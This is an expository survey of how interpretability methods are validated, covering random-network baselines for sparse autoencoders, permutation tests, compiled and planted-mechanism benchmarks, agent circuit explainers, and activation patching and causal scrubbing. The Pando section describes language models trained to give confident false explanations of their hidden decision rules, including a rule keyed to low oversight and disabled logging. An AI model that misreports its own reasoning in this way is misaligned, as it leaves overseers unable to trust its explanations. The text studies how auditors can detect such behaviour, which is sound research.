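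The trained and random models did differ on one measure, which was how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained Pythia, features in later layers responded to a greater variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random versions, features mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. So the result shows that an average interpretability score counts a feature for a single word as much as a feature for an idea, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

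### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A random control can also leave the network alone and randomise the interpreter. An SAE has an encoder, which decides from the activations $x$ how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds a direction $d_j$ for each feature and rebuilds the activations as $\hat x = \sum_j z_j d_j$ plus a constant. Training normally adjusts both. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three versions that could learn only in part:

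- **Frozen decoder.** The directions $d_j$ are random and never change. Only the encoder and the constant learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start at random and can turn, but after each training step the program pulls back any whose cosine similarity with its starting direction has fallen below 0.8.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine which inputs activate a feature are random and fixed. The activation threshold and the decoder learn.

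According to the abstract, these baselines nearly match fully trained SAEs. They score 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Sparse probing finds the one feature that best separates texts with and without some concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well it predicts the concept. In causal editing, researchers transfer feature values from one word to another. For example, giving "Paris" feature values from "Tokyo" should change the model's answer about Paris's country to Japan but leave its answer about the language as French.

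Those figures come from comparisons with different baselines. The table gives the main results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, at a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
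| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but is much worse at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on editing but is worse at probing. On interpretability, the soft-frozen version of the SAE scored 0.88, whereas only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7.

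The editing scores should also be measured from 0.5, because an edit that does nothing would get that score. Each score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, and an edit that does nothing fails completely on the first and succeeds completely on the second. In the language model Llama-3-8B, one frozen decoder explained none of the variance and scored at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. In the table, the frozen decoder's editing effect, measured from 0.5, is about a quarter of the trained SAE's.

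That leaves the soft-frozen decoder as the main evidence on editing, and it is not very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to the start. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature would almost never lie within the permitted range of any random direction, but a learned feature could be useful without matching a true one perfectly. However, when they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which reduces that 0.6 to 0.31, the editing score was still 0.68.

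With three training runs of each version, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Training the whole SAE therefore helps, but the advantage on probing is so small that a good score alone is weak evidence that the features are the network's own. Among 73,728 features, one will probably correlate with almost any concept. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a verdict on SAEs. They ask anyone who proposes a new SAE to train the three baselines on the same data and report the gap on each measure.

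They also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they had chosen. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them to make each example. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent, and 99.9 per cent when all features were equally common. This advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where partly frozen TopK SAEs again came close to the trained one. Unlike real features, the artificial ones were also active independently of each other.

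Some SAE researchers have since looked for measures beyond reconstruction. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, cite the random baselines as one reason for doing so. They check whether a feature stays active when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. When they raised the number of features that could be active at once in GPT-2 from 32 to 128, reconstruction improved, but the share of rare features that survived a paraphrase fell from 64.5 to 49.7 per cent. A feature from a partly random SAE might also pass this stability test, so the test would complement the frozen baselines but couldn't replace them.

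### The dead salmon and a statistical test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some signals predicted the emotions by chance.

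In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) produced a similar result with BERT, an older language model. They gave it random parameters, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe to predict from its activations whether each review was positive. The probe did better than guessing on sentences it had not seen. Presumably the random layers passed on some information about which words a review contained, and a simple classifier can use words like "awful" to predict whether a review is positive, even without BERT.

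Their remedy is to replace guessing with random networks as the standard of comparison. An auditor would:

1. Choose a score $T$ for the explanation, such as the accuracy of a probe, and calculate it for the trained network.
2. Create $B$ networks with the same architecture and random parameters.
3. Run the whole interpreter on each one, including any training the interpreter needs, and calculate the same score.
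4. Count how many random networks score at least as high as the trained one, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T \ge T_{\text{trained}}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose the bank removes the sex field from its records, and the regulator's analyst finds that a probe can still predict an applicant's sex from the network's activations with 82 per cent accuracy. He repeats the analysis on 99 random networks, 3 of which reach at least 82 per cent. Then $p = (3+1)/(99+1) = 0.04$. The added 1s count the trained network itself, so 4 of the 100 networks reach at least 82 per cent. If the trained network were no different from the random ones in this respect, it would have a 4 per cent chance of ranking that high. Without the added 1s, a trained network that beat all the random ones would get $p = 0$, which no finite number of comparisons can justify.

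Comparing the probe's accuracy with 50 per cent, the accuracy of guessing, would have been misleading here, because occupation and hours are correlated with sex, and random layers mix these fields without erasing them. Most of the random networks might reach 75 per cent, in which case training accounts for only a small part of the probe's success.

Méloux and colleagues ran the test on BERT with 20 random networks. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than guessing on every trained layer, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did significantly better than those on the random networks in the middle layers.

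With only 20 random networks, however, the lowest possible $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048, and a single random network that ties with the trained one raises it to 0.095. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that BERT learned nothing relevant, especially as its later layers were starting to outperform the random ones. An auditor who tests twelve layers and corrects for multiple tests needs a $p$ of at most 0.05/12, which takes at least 239 random networks. This is easy with a small probe. With an SAE that takes 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, as in the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, even 99 random networks would take nearly 50 days.

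The auditor also has to decide what to randomise. Méloux and colleagues suggest random parameters, random rotations of the activations or shuffled labels. When they tested whether a Pythia model represents the locations of places, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above, because the embeddings already contained some geographic information. This comparison is stricter, and it measures only what the trained layers add to the embeddings.

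They describe beating a random network as "a very low bar". More broadly, they propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state in advance which questions it should answer, what form it can take and how they will measure its errors, then report how uncertain it is. If two incompatible circuits explain the same behaviour equally well, the reported uncertainty should include both, even if each easily beats the random networks.

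### What passing does not show

A low $p$ shows that the trained network differs from random ones in a way that affects the score. It does not mean that the explanation has a 96 per cent chance of being true. In the example, training may have made sex easier to read from the activations even if the later layers ignore it. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes extracted information that the network did not use for its task.

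Researchers still sometimes infer more from passing this test than it shows. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the 2018 procedure to a new kind of image network. Its heatmaps changed a great deal as the parameters became random. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but noisy heatmaps would have changed too.

Even a heatmap without noise can pass this test and be wrong. Suppose a programming error at the bank swaps the labels "sex" and "schooling" in the heatmaps of both the trained and the random networks. Every rank correlation between the trained and random heatmaps is then the same as with the right labels, so the faulty chart passes whenever the correct one does. To find the error, the regulator would have to change the sex field in some records, run the network again and see that its output changed even though the chart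 showed no importance for sex.

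## Networks with known mechanisms as a test

If the regulator ran the bank's faulty interpreter on a network that she knew used only schooling, the chart would attribute the network's decisions to sex instead, and she would see the error immediately. Knowing the network's mechanism lets her check the interpreter's explanation against the correct one, which she can't do with a stability test or a random control.

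Researchers have often tested circuit-finding tools against circuits that people had identified by hand in ordinary networks. The best-known example is a circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found that this circuit is a poor standard for testing these tools. They replaced the activations of one component at a time with its activations on another sentence. On average, this changed the output 2.8 per cent of the time for components in the circuit and 0.9 per cent for those outside it, but some outside components had more effect than some inside. They excluded one early layer from the comparison, although replacing its activations changed the output 99.9 per cent of the time. The circuit omits that layer because the original study had not examined it.

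### Compiling a program into a transformer

Researchers can also start with a mechanism and build a network that carries it out. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates programs in a language called RASP into transformer weights.

A RASP program works on sequences with one value per token. Its two kinds of operation match the two kinds of layer in a transformer. Elementwise operations change each value separately, as the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers do. Select-and-aggregate operations move information between positions, as the attention layers do. "Select" picks which positions each position reads from, and "aggregate" averages the values there.

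The program below calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x" at each position. The table shows how it runs on the input "x a c x".

| Line of the program | Result | Layer that does the work |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | 1, 0, 0, 1 | First MLP layer |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Each position selects itself and all earlier ones | Second attention layer |
| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | Second attention layer |

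Tracr produces the transformer in six steps:

1. Turn the program into a graph, with one node for each operation and arrows from the values it uses.
2. List every value that each node could produce. This is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
3. Translate each node separately. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP block that acts as a lookup table or approximates a numerical function, and a select-and-aggregate operation becomes an attention head.
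4. Assign the blocks to layers so that each one comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own place in the residual stream, the list of numbers at each position that all layers read from and add to.
6. Fill in the weight matrices.

For this program, the residual stream has 14 numbers per position. Twelve hold the input and its position, one holds `is_x`, and one holds `frac_prevs`. At the third position, the attention head gives the tokens "x", "a" and "c" weights of almost exactly 1/3 each, so it averages their `is_x` values of 1, 0 and 0 and writes 1/3 as `frac_prevs`. The network has four layers because attention and MLP layers must alternate, starting with attention, but the first and last layers do nothing. The true circuit therefore runs from the tokens through the first MLP layer and the second attention layer to the output.

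Compiled networks differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and every variable has its own place, whereas trained networks appear to pack many features into the same units. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more like trained ones by training them to work with a shorter residual stream. The fraction program still worked when its residual stream was shortened from 14 numbers to 6. A program that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy when compressed, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. The compressed network had started to store each token's target position as a single number instead of using a separate place for each possible position, so the compiler's labels no longer described exactly how it reached its answers.

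### Training more natural weights around the same circuit

Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by training a new transformer on the mechanism as well as the answers. The new network has up to four attention heads per layer, usually more than the program needs. They assign each component of the compiled network to a component in the same layer of the new one, and the rest are outside the circuit. Training then uses three penalties:

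1. **Swaps inside the circuit.** Take two inputs, a base and a source. Run the new network on the base, but replace one circuit component's activations with those from the source. Make the same swap in the compiled network and penalise any difference between the two outputs.
2. **Swaps outside the circuit.** Replace the activations of a component outside the circuit in the same way, and penalise any departure from the correct answer for the base.
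3. **Ordinary errors.** Penalise wrong answers when no activations have been swapped.

Suppose the base is "x a c x" and the source is "a x x a". With the source's values of `is_x` swapped in, the compiled network takes running averages of 0, 1, 1, 0 and outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The new network must learn to give the same output when the activations of its corresponding MLP layer are replaced with those from the source.

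The second penalty matters because a network can pass every swap inside the circuit while components outside it still affect the output. Suppose the program computes $3x + 2$ and the new network adds the outputs of three components, $3x + 2$, $x$ and $-x$. Only the first belongs to the circuit. The other two cancel, so the answer is right and swapping the first component has the expected effect. But swapping only the second changes the output, even though it is outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues found such effects in networks trained without this penalty.

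The InterpBench collection has 86 networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit. The main networks were trained until both kinds of swap gave the right output every time on validation data, which usually took one to eight hours on one graphics processor. For the fraction program, InterpBench compares the distribution of weights in one matrix with that of a normally trained network. The divergence (a measure of difference that is 0 for identical distributions) was 0.16 for the InterpBench network and 6.87 for the compiled one.

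The known circuits are still an imperfect answer key. In the 16 main networks, swapping any one component outside the circuit changed at most 9 per cent of the outputs, but setting some of these components to zero had a much larger effect. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activations at once, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63 to 100 per cent. For the fraction program, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the correct value, though 84 per cent were within 0.25. They note that such a drastic change can produce activations the network never normally has. For later networks, they swapped about half of the outside components together during training, so that the others could not learn to act as backups.

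### How to mark an interpreter

Suppose the true circuit has 10 connections and a tool returns 12, of which 8 are right. Precision is the share of returned connections that are right, 8/12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of true connections that the tool found, 8/10, or 0.80. Returning every connection in the network would give perfect recall but low precision, and returning only the most obvious one would probably do the reverse. The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is 0.73 here.

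Many tools give each connection a score and leave the user to choose a cut-off. To compare tools without relying on a single cut-off, Gupta and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs and plotted recall against the share of connections outside the circuit that the tool wrongly returned. If the network in the example has 60 possible connections, 50 are outside the circuit, and the tool wrongly returned 4 of those, or 8 per cent. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

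### Results for circuits and variables

Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-finding tools on the 16 main networks. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose activations can be replaced with those from another input with little effect. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep, with one version for components and another for connections. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the importance of all connections at once, and its integrated version averages those gradients over several points.

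ACDC clearly beat both plain attribution patching and subnetwork probing on components. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a score from attribution patching about 91 per cent of the time and higher than one from probing about 74 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. ACDC's advantage over subnetwork probing on connections was statistically significant but tiny, and ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from integrated attribution patching. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, had found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

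These rankings may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. They found very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until every swap succeeded. Small gradients would put methods that rely on plain gradients at a disadvantage they might not have in an ordinary network.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), compared interpreters on four tasks and five models in two tracks. In the first track, for tools that find circuits, entrants submit circuits of several sizes, and the score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). Faithfulness means how well the circuit does the task when everything else is removed. This score can be computed without knowing the correct circuit, so it works on ordinary language models, but it could give a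 high score to a circuit that the model doesn't use, like those Drori found in weight-sparse transformers.

The second track is for methods that find a variable from the task in the network's activations. In $17 + 25$, for instance, one variable is whether to carry a 1 from the units to the tens. If an interpreter has found where the network stores the carry, replacing the stored value with the one from $11 + 22$, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The known mechanism is a model of the task, and researchers still have to test whether the network follows it.

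Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to keep were best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn where a chosen variable is stored, was best at locating variables. SAE features did no better there than the network's own units. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since distributed alignment search learns from information about the variable and an SAE learns its dictionary without it. But the result still matters to analysts who hope an SAE will have already separated out the variable they need.

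Entrants to the 2025 shared task improved on these results. Combining several methods helped find circuits, as did removing components whose effect on the model's behaviour was unstable. More flexible nonlinear methods did much better than earlier ones at locating variables. These results are harder to interpret, because a flexible enough method may construct the variable from other information in the activations instead of finding where the network keeps it.

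### AI agents that explain circuits

A correct circuit still needs an explanation of what each part does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could write these explanations. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 labelled components. They traced each component back to the line of RASP it implements, then labelled it with one of five roles and a short description. They left out the famous GPT-2 circuit because an agent might remember the published explanation.

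An agent receives the circuit and a few example inputs and outputs. For each component, it inspects the activations, proposes a role, and tests the proposal by writing and running code that changes activations. If the evidence contradicts the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three times. Finally, it describes what the whole network does.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
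|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components are labelled "mapper", so an agent that always chose that role would score 0.44. Describing the components is a harder test, and the best agent earned only 59 per cent of the possible marks.

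The agents rarely failed at forming hypotheses but had more trouble testing them. In a sample of 17 components, human raters judged that the agents' observations fully supported nearly all the hypotheses from the three stronger models. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests were often incomplete.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without imposing their procedure. It described the task correctly in 77 per cent of cases, as often as their own agent did with the same underlying model. But it changed activations in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. A high score for describing the task therefore doesn't prove that an agent has learned anything from the network's internals.

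### Hiding a decision rule in a language model

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how much an interpreter reveals beyond what the network's behaviour already shows. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to follow hidden decision rules. Each copy answers yes-or-no questions about whether to buy a car, watch a film or treat a request as a policy violation.

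Each question lists ten fields, such as a car's price, colour and horsepower. The rule is a decision tree of depth 1 to 4 that uses as many fields as its depth. One tree of depth 3 answers yes if oversight is low, logging is off and a risk score is above 70. Zhong and colleagues trained each copy on 100,000 examples in about 1,000 different wordings, and kept it only if it got more than 95 per cent of decisions right in a wording it had not seen.

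They also controlled the model's explanations. They trained a third of the copies to give only decisions, a third to add the true reason, and a third to add a confident false reason based on fields the rule never uses. A copy in the last group still decides by risk and oversight, but its explanation might cite the user's trust score.

An agent then sees ten questions with the model's answers and has to predict its answers to 90 more. GPT-5.1 writes a likely rule, and GPT-4.1 applies it. In each version of the test, the agent gets either nothing else or the output of one tool on the same ten questions. One of these tools gives the model its own answer followed by "because" and lets it continue, without looking inside the model.

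Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let $D$ be the ten examples, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new question and $Y$ the model's answer to it. If $\mathrm{Acc}^*$ is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the given information, then

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D,V,X)}$$

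where $I$ is the information that the tool's output adds about the answer, measured with natural logarithms. If it adds 0.02, the best possible accuracy rises by at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10 percentage points. If the examples and the model's explanation already determine the answer, no tool can improve on them.

### Which tools helped

The table gives the percentage of new answers predicted correctly, averaged over the four depths and three kinds of question. The last column gives the F1 score for naming the fields in the rule when the model had not been trained to explain itself.

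| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation | Fields found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

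Relevance patching is a gradient method with modified rules for the backward pass, similar to those of layer-wise relevance propagation. The logit lens turns activations from intermediate layers directly into predictions of the next token. Circuit tracing follows influence between learned features from layer to layer.

Asking the model to explain itself was the best method when its explanations were true. When they were false, asking was worse than using the examples alone, and the agent's rules included the false fields more often than chance would predict. Relevance patching raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points over the examples alone when the model had no training in explaining itself, and by 3.7 when its explanations were false. Plain gradients added 2.9 and 2.6 points in the same two conditions. The logit lens, SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any condition.

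The benefit also depended on how complicated the rule was. The next table gives accuracy for the models with no training in explaining themselves.

| Depth of rule | Examples only | Gradient | Relevance patching | SAE features | Circuit tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 92.3 |
| 2 | 83.9 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| 3 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 70.9 | 65.9 | 65.0 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 60.8 | 58.0 | 57.2 |

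At depth 1, ten examples are usually enough without any tool. At depth 4, relevance patching raised the agent's F1 score for naming the right fields from 34.0 to 56.7, but accuracy rose by less than four points. A rule of depth 4 has 16 possible endpoints, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them. Even an agent that knew all four fields would therefore have to guess the model's decision at six or more endpoints.

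When explanations were absent or false, relevance patching improved accuracy by about 10 points in tests with three examples instead of ten, and the gain shrank as the number of examples grew. The gain also varied with the wording used in training. On the car questions, it was 6.3 points for models trained on varied text and 2.2 points for models trained on one fixed prose format.

Some of the improvement could come from better reasoning rather than new information. The limit that Zhong and colleagues prove applies to the best possible predictor, and GPT-5.1 isn't one. They also tested a simple program that generates 200,000 decision trees, discards those that conflict with the ten examples and predicts by a vote among the rest. It uses no information from inside the model, yet it scored 77.1 per cent with no explanations and 78.5 per cent with false ones, about as well as the agent with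 gradients. The program is given the fact that the rule is a tree, which an auditor of a real model would not know. Still, its scores suggest that better reasoning about the same ten examples could account for a gain as large as the one from plain gradients.

### Why gradients helped more than features

Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the tools' importance scores for five car fields, each with two possible values, depended on which field it was, what value it had and whether the rule used it. Whether the rule used the field accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in relevance patching's scores and 19 per cent in those from plain gradients. For the logit lens, it accounted for only 2 per cent, while which field it was accounted for 47 per cent. The logit lens scores thus mainly indicated that the question mentioned colour or condition, whether or not the model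 used it.

Across all ten fields, relevance patching ranked a field in the rule above one outside it 90 per cent of the time, and plain gradients did so 85 per cent of the time. Scores from SAE features did no better than chance, possibly because the SAEs came from an existing collection, Gemma Scope, whose dictionaries did not change when Zhong and colleagues trained the new rules into the model. If that training created new directions in the activations, the dictionaries might have no features for them.

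The researchers then asked Claude Code to improve the agent. Claude Code tried 78 versions in about 25 hours, for roughly 600 dollars. On the film and policy questions, which Claude Code had not used for development, the final version scored 80.6 per cent, compared with 79.2 for relevance patching. Claude Code discarded more than 45 attempts, some of which used SAE features or attention weights, and found no useful new source of information.

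Zhong and colleagues determined which fields each trained copy used by replacing each field's value 10,000 times while holding the others fixed, and checking how often the answer changed. The regulator could test the sex field in the bank's model the same way, since it would not be limited to ten queries. Interpreters are more useful when queries are limited, or when the relevant inputs are too varied to test, as with a language model that accepts any text.

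### Whether the easy case predicts the hard one

The main objection to all these tests is that planted mechanisms are much simpler than learned ones. An InterpBench network performs one small algorithm, and the circuits in AgenticInterpBench have fewer than two components on average. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks such as InterpBench and MIB are too tightly controlled to contribute much to understanding frontier models.

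A proposed competition would use models that solve olympiad mathematics problems. An entrant's method gets a problem that a model has solved and predicts whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes in specified ways, such as having different numbers. The organisers can check the prediction by running the model on the new versions. In early trials with one model, a probe was right 58 per cent of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. This test is far more realistic, but the organisers have no known mechanism to check a method against. A method could predict failure from signs of uncertainty without identifying how the model solves the problem.

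Defenders of testing on planted mechanisms reply that a tool that fails on these easier networks should not be trusted on harder ones. Gupta and colleagues say that methods unable to recover accurate circuits in InterpBench will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models. Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument for Pando, and Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled networks a minimum bar.

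This reply is convincing only if the planted network is easier for the tool being tested. InterpBench's tiny gradients may make it harder for gradient methods than an ordinary network. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs because their networks had too few features for a meaningful result. Lindner and colleagues concede that some methods might rely on properties that only real models have. Failure in Pando is harder to dismiss, because Gemma is an ordinary language model apart from the added rule. Gradients could identify the fields in that rule, so the information was available, although the SAEs may have failed because their dictionaries were fixed.

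An interpreter's success on a simple mechanism is weaker evidence than its failure. Khan and colleagues tried three of their agents on a circuit in the language model Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. The circuit has ten components, some of which look important but have little effect on the answer. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's, and only one of Gemini's ten, with seven of Gemini's judged wrong. Gemini often treated activations that merely correlated with the answer as causes of it. Yet it had earned the highest marks on AgenticInterpBench for both component and task descriptions. This is only one circuit, but it suggests that a ranking based on small planted circuits may not hold for a trained model.

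The regulator can reduce the gap by testing the interpreter on networks with planted mechanisms. She could train 40 networks with the bank's architecture on similar records, 20 with a rule that uses sex and 20 with a rule that ignores it, and have an analyst run the interpreter without knowing which is which. If he failed to detect the use of sex in 5 of the 20 networks that used it, a chart showing no use of sex in the bank's own network would offer little reassurance. If he classified all 40 correctly, such a chart would be more reassuring, but only about rules like those she had planted.

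## Testing explanations by changing activations

The regulator can use planted mechanisms to measure how often an interpreter is right about networks she trained herself. She can test an explanation of the bank's own network by changing the network's activations. If the analyst claims a circuit of 12 connections decides the score, the regulator can change the signals on all the other connections and see whether the score stays the same.

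### Replacing the signals outside a circuit

Take the GPT-2 circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". To test it, a researcher would:

1. Run the whole network on the sentence and record the probability it gives to each possible next token.
2. Choose replacement values for the signals on the connections outside the circuit.
3. Run the network on the same sentence again. Components in the circuit compute as usual, but when a signal would reach one of them over an excluded connection, the component receives the replacement.
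4. Compare the new probabilities with the old ones.
5. Repeat this on many sentences and average the results.

If the circuit contains everything that matters for the task, the probabilities should hardly change. Activation patching means putting activations from one run of a network into another run. Researchers also patch one component at a time to find which components affect an answer.

The replacement values can be zeros, averages over many prompts, or activations from another prompt, called the donor. Using a donor is called resampling. The choice matters even for a correct circuit. Suppose a unit in the circuit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 5)$, where $a$ comes from inside the circuit and is 0 or 1, while $b$ comes from outside and is 5 on every prompt. Since $b$ never varies, it carries no information about the prompt, so a researcher could reasonably leave it out of the circuit.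 Replacing $b$ with an average or a donor value leaves it at 5, and the unit still outputs $a$. Replacing $b$ with zero changes the unit's output to $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 5)$, which is always 0, so the circuit fails.

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for donors on similar grounds. When researchers call a component irrelevant, they must mean that its activations carry no information about the current prompt that the task requires, though the network may still need those activations to look normal. They can't mean that the network never uses the component's output, because replacing that output with enormous numbers breaks the network in practice. A donor's activation looks normal and is unrelated to the current prompt, whereas an average may not look normal. For example, if a component always outputs −1 or 1, equally often, its average is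 0, which it never outputs.

Donors also have a weakness, because the components in the circuit then receive a mixture of signals from two sentences, which perhaps no single sentence could produce.

### Scoring the match

An early faithfulness score compared the overall performance of a circuit and the full model. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives it as $|F(C) - F(M)|$, where $F$ is a measure such as accuracy, $C$ is the circuit and $M$ is the full model. The circuit counts as faithful if the difference is small. But if each is right on 80 of 100 prompts, and not the same 80, the difference is zero even though one is right and the other wrong on as many as 40 prompts.

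The more usual score now compares the two sets of probabilities on each prompt, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In words, this is how much less probability the circuit gives to a token than the full network does, measured on a logarithmic scale and averaged over the tokens in proportion to the full network's probabilities. If $p$ is the full network's distribution and $q$ the circuit's, then

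$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the network gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2, while the circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.09. The divergence rises to 0.83 if the circuit gives them 0.2 and 0.8.

To make higher scores better, researchers put a minus sign in front of the average. For a circuit $S$ and a type of replacement $a$, the faithfulness score is

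$$F_a(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x) \parallel p_{S,a}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over prompts. A perfect score is 0. The score depends on $a$ as well as $S$, so a researcher who reports a circuit's faithfulness without naming the replacement has left out half of the measurement.

### Causal scrubbing

The circuit test checks whether the retained parts are enough, but not whether each part computes what the analyst thinks it does. Causal scrubbing tests both by replacing every activation that the hypothesis allows it to replace.

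Suppose the analyst claims that one unit in the bank's network checks whether an applicant works more than 35 hours, that another checks for more than 12 years of schooling, and that the score is high if either check succeeds. According to him, nothing else matters. Anna works 40 hours and has 10 years of schooling. To compute her scrubbed score, the regulator would:

1. Pick another applicant who also works more than 35 hours, say 50, and give the first unit those hours. It gets all its other inputs, including sex, from a third applicant chosen at random.
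2. Pick someone else with 12 years of schooling or less, and treat the second unit in the same way.
3. Give every other unit its activation for a random applicant.
4. Let the network finish the calculation from these activations.

The full algorithm works backwards from the output, so it may first replace Anna with anyone else for whom at least one check succeeds. The regulator repeats this for many applicants and compares the network's average error under these replacements with its normal error. If the hours unit also responds to sex, a random person's sex now affects Anna's score, and the error will probably rise. An ordinary circuit test would miss the unit's response to sex because it would keep the hours unit and all its inputs.

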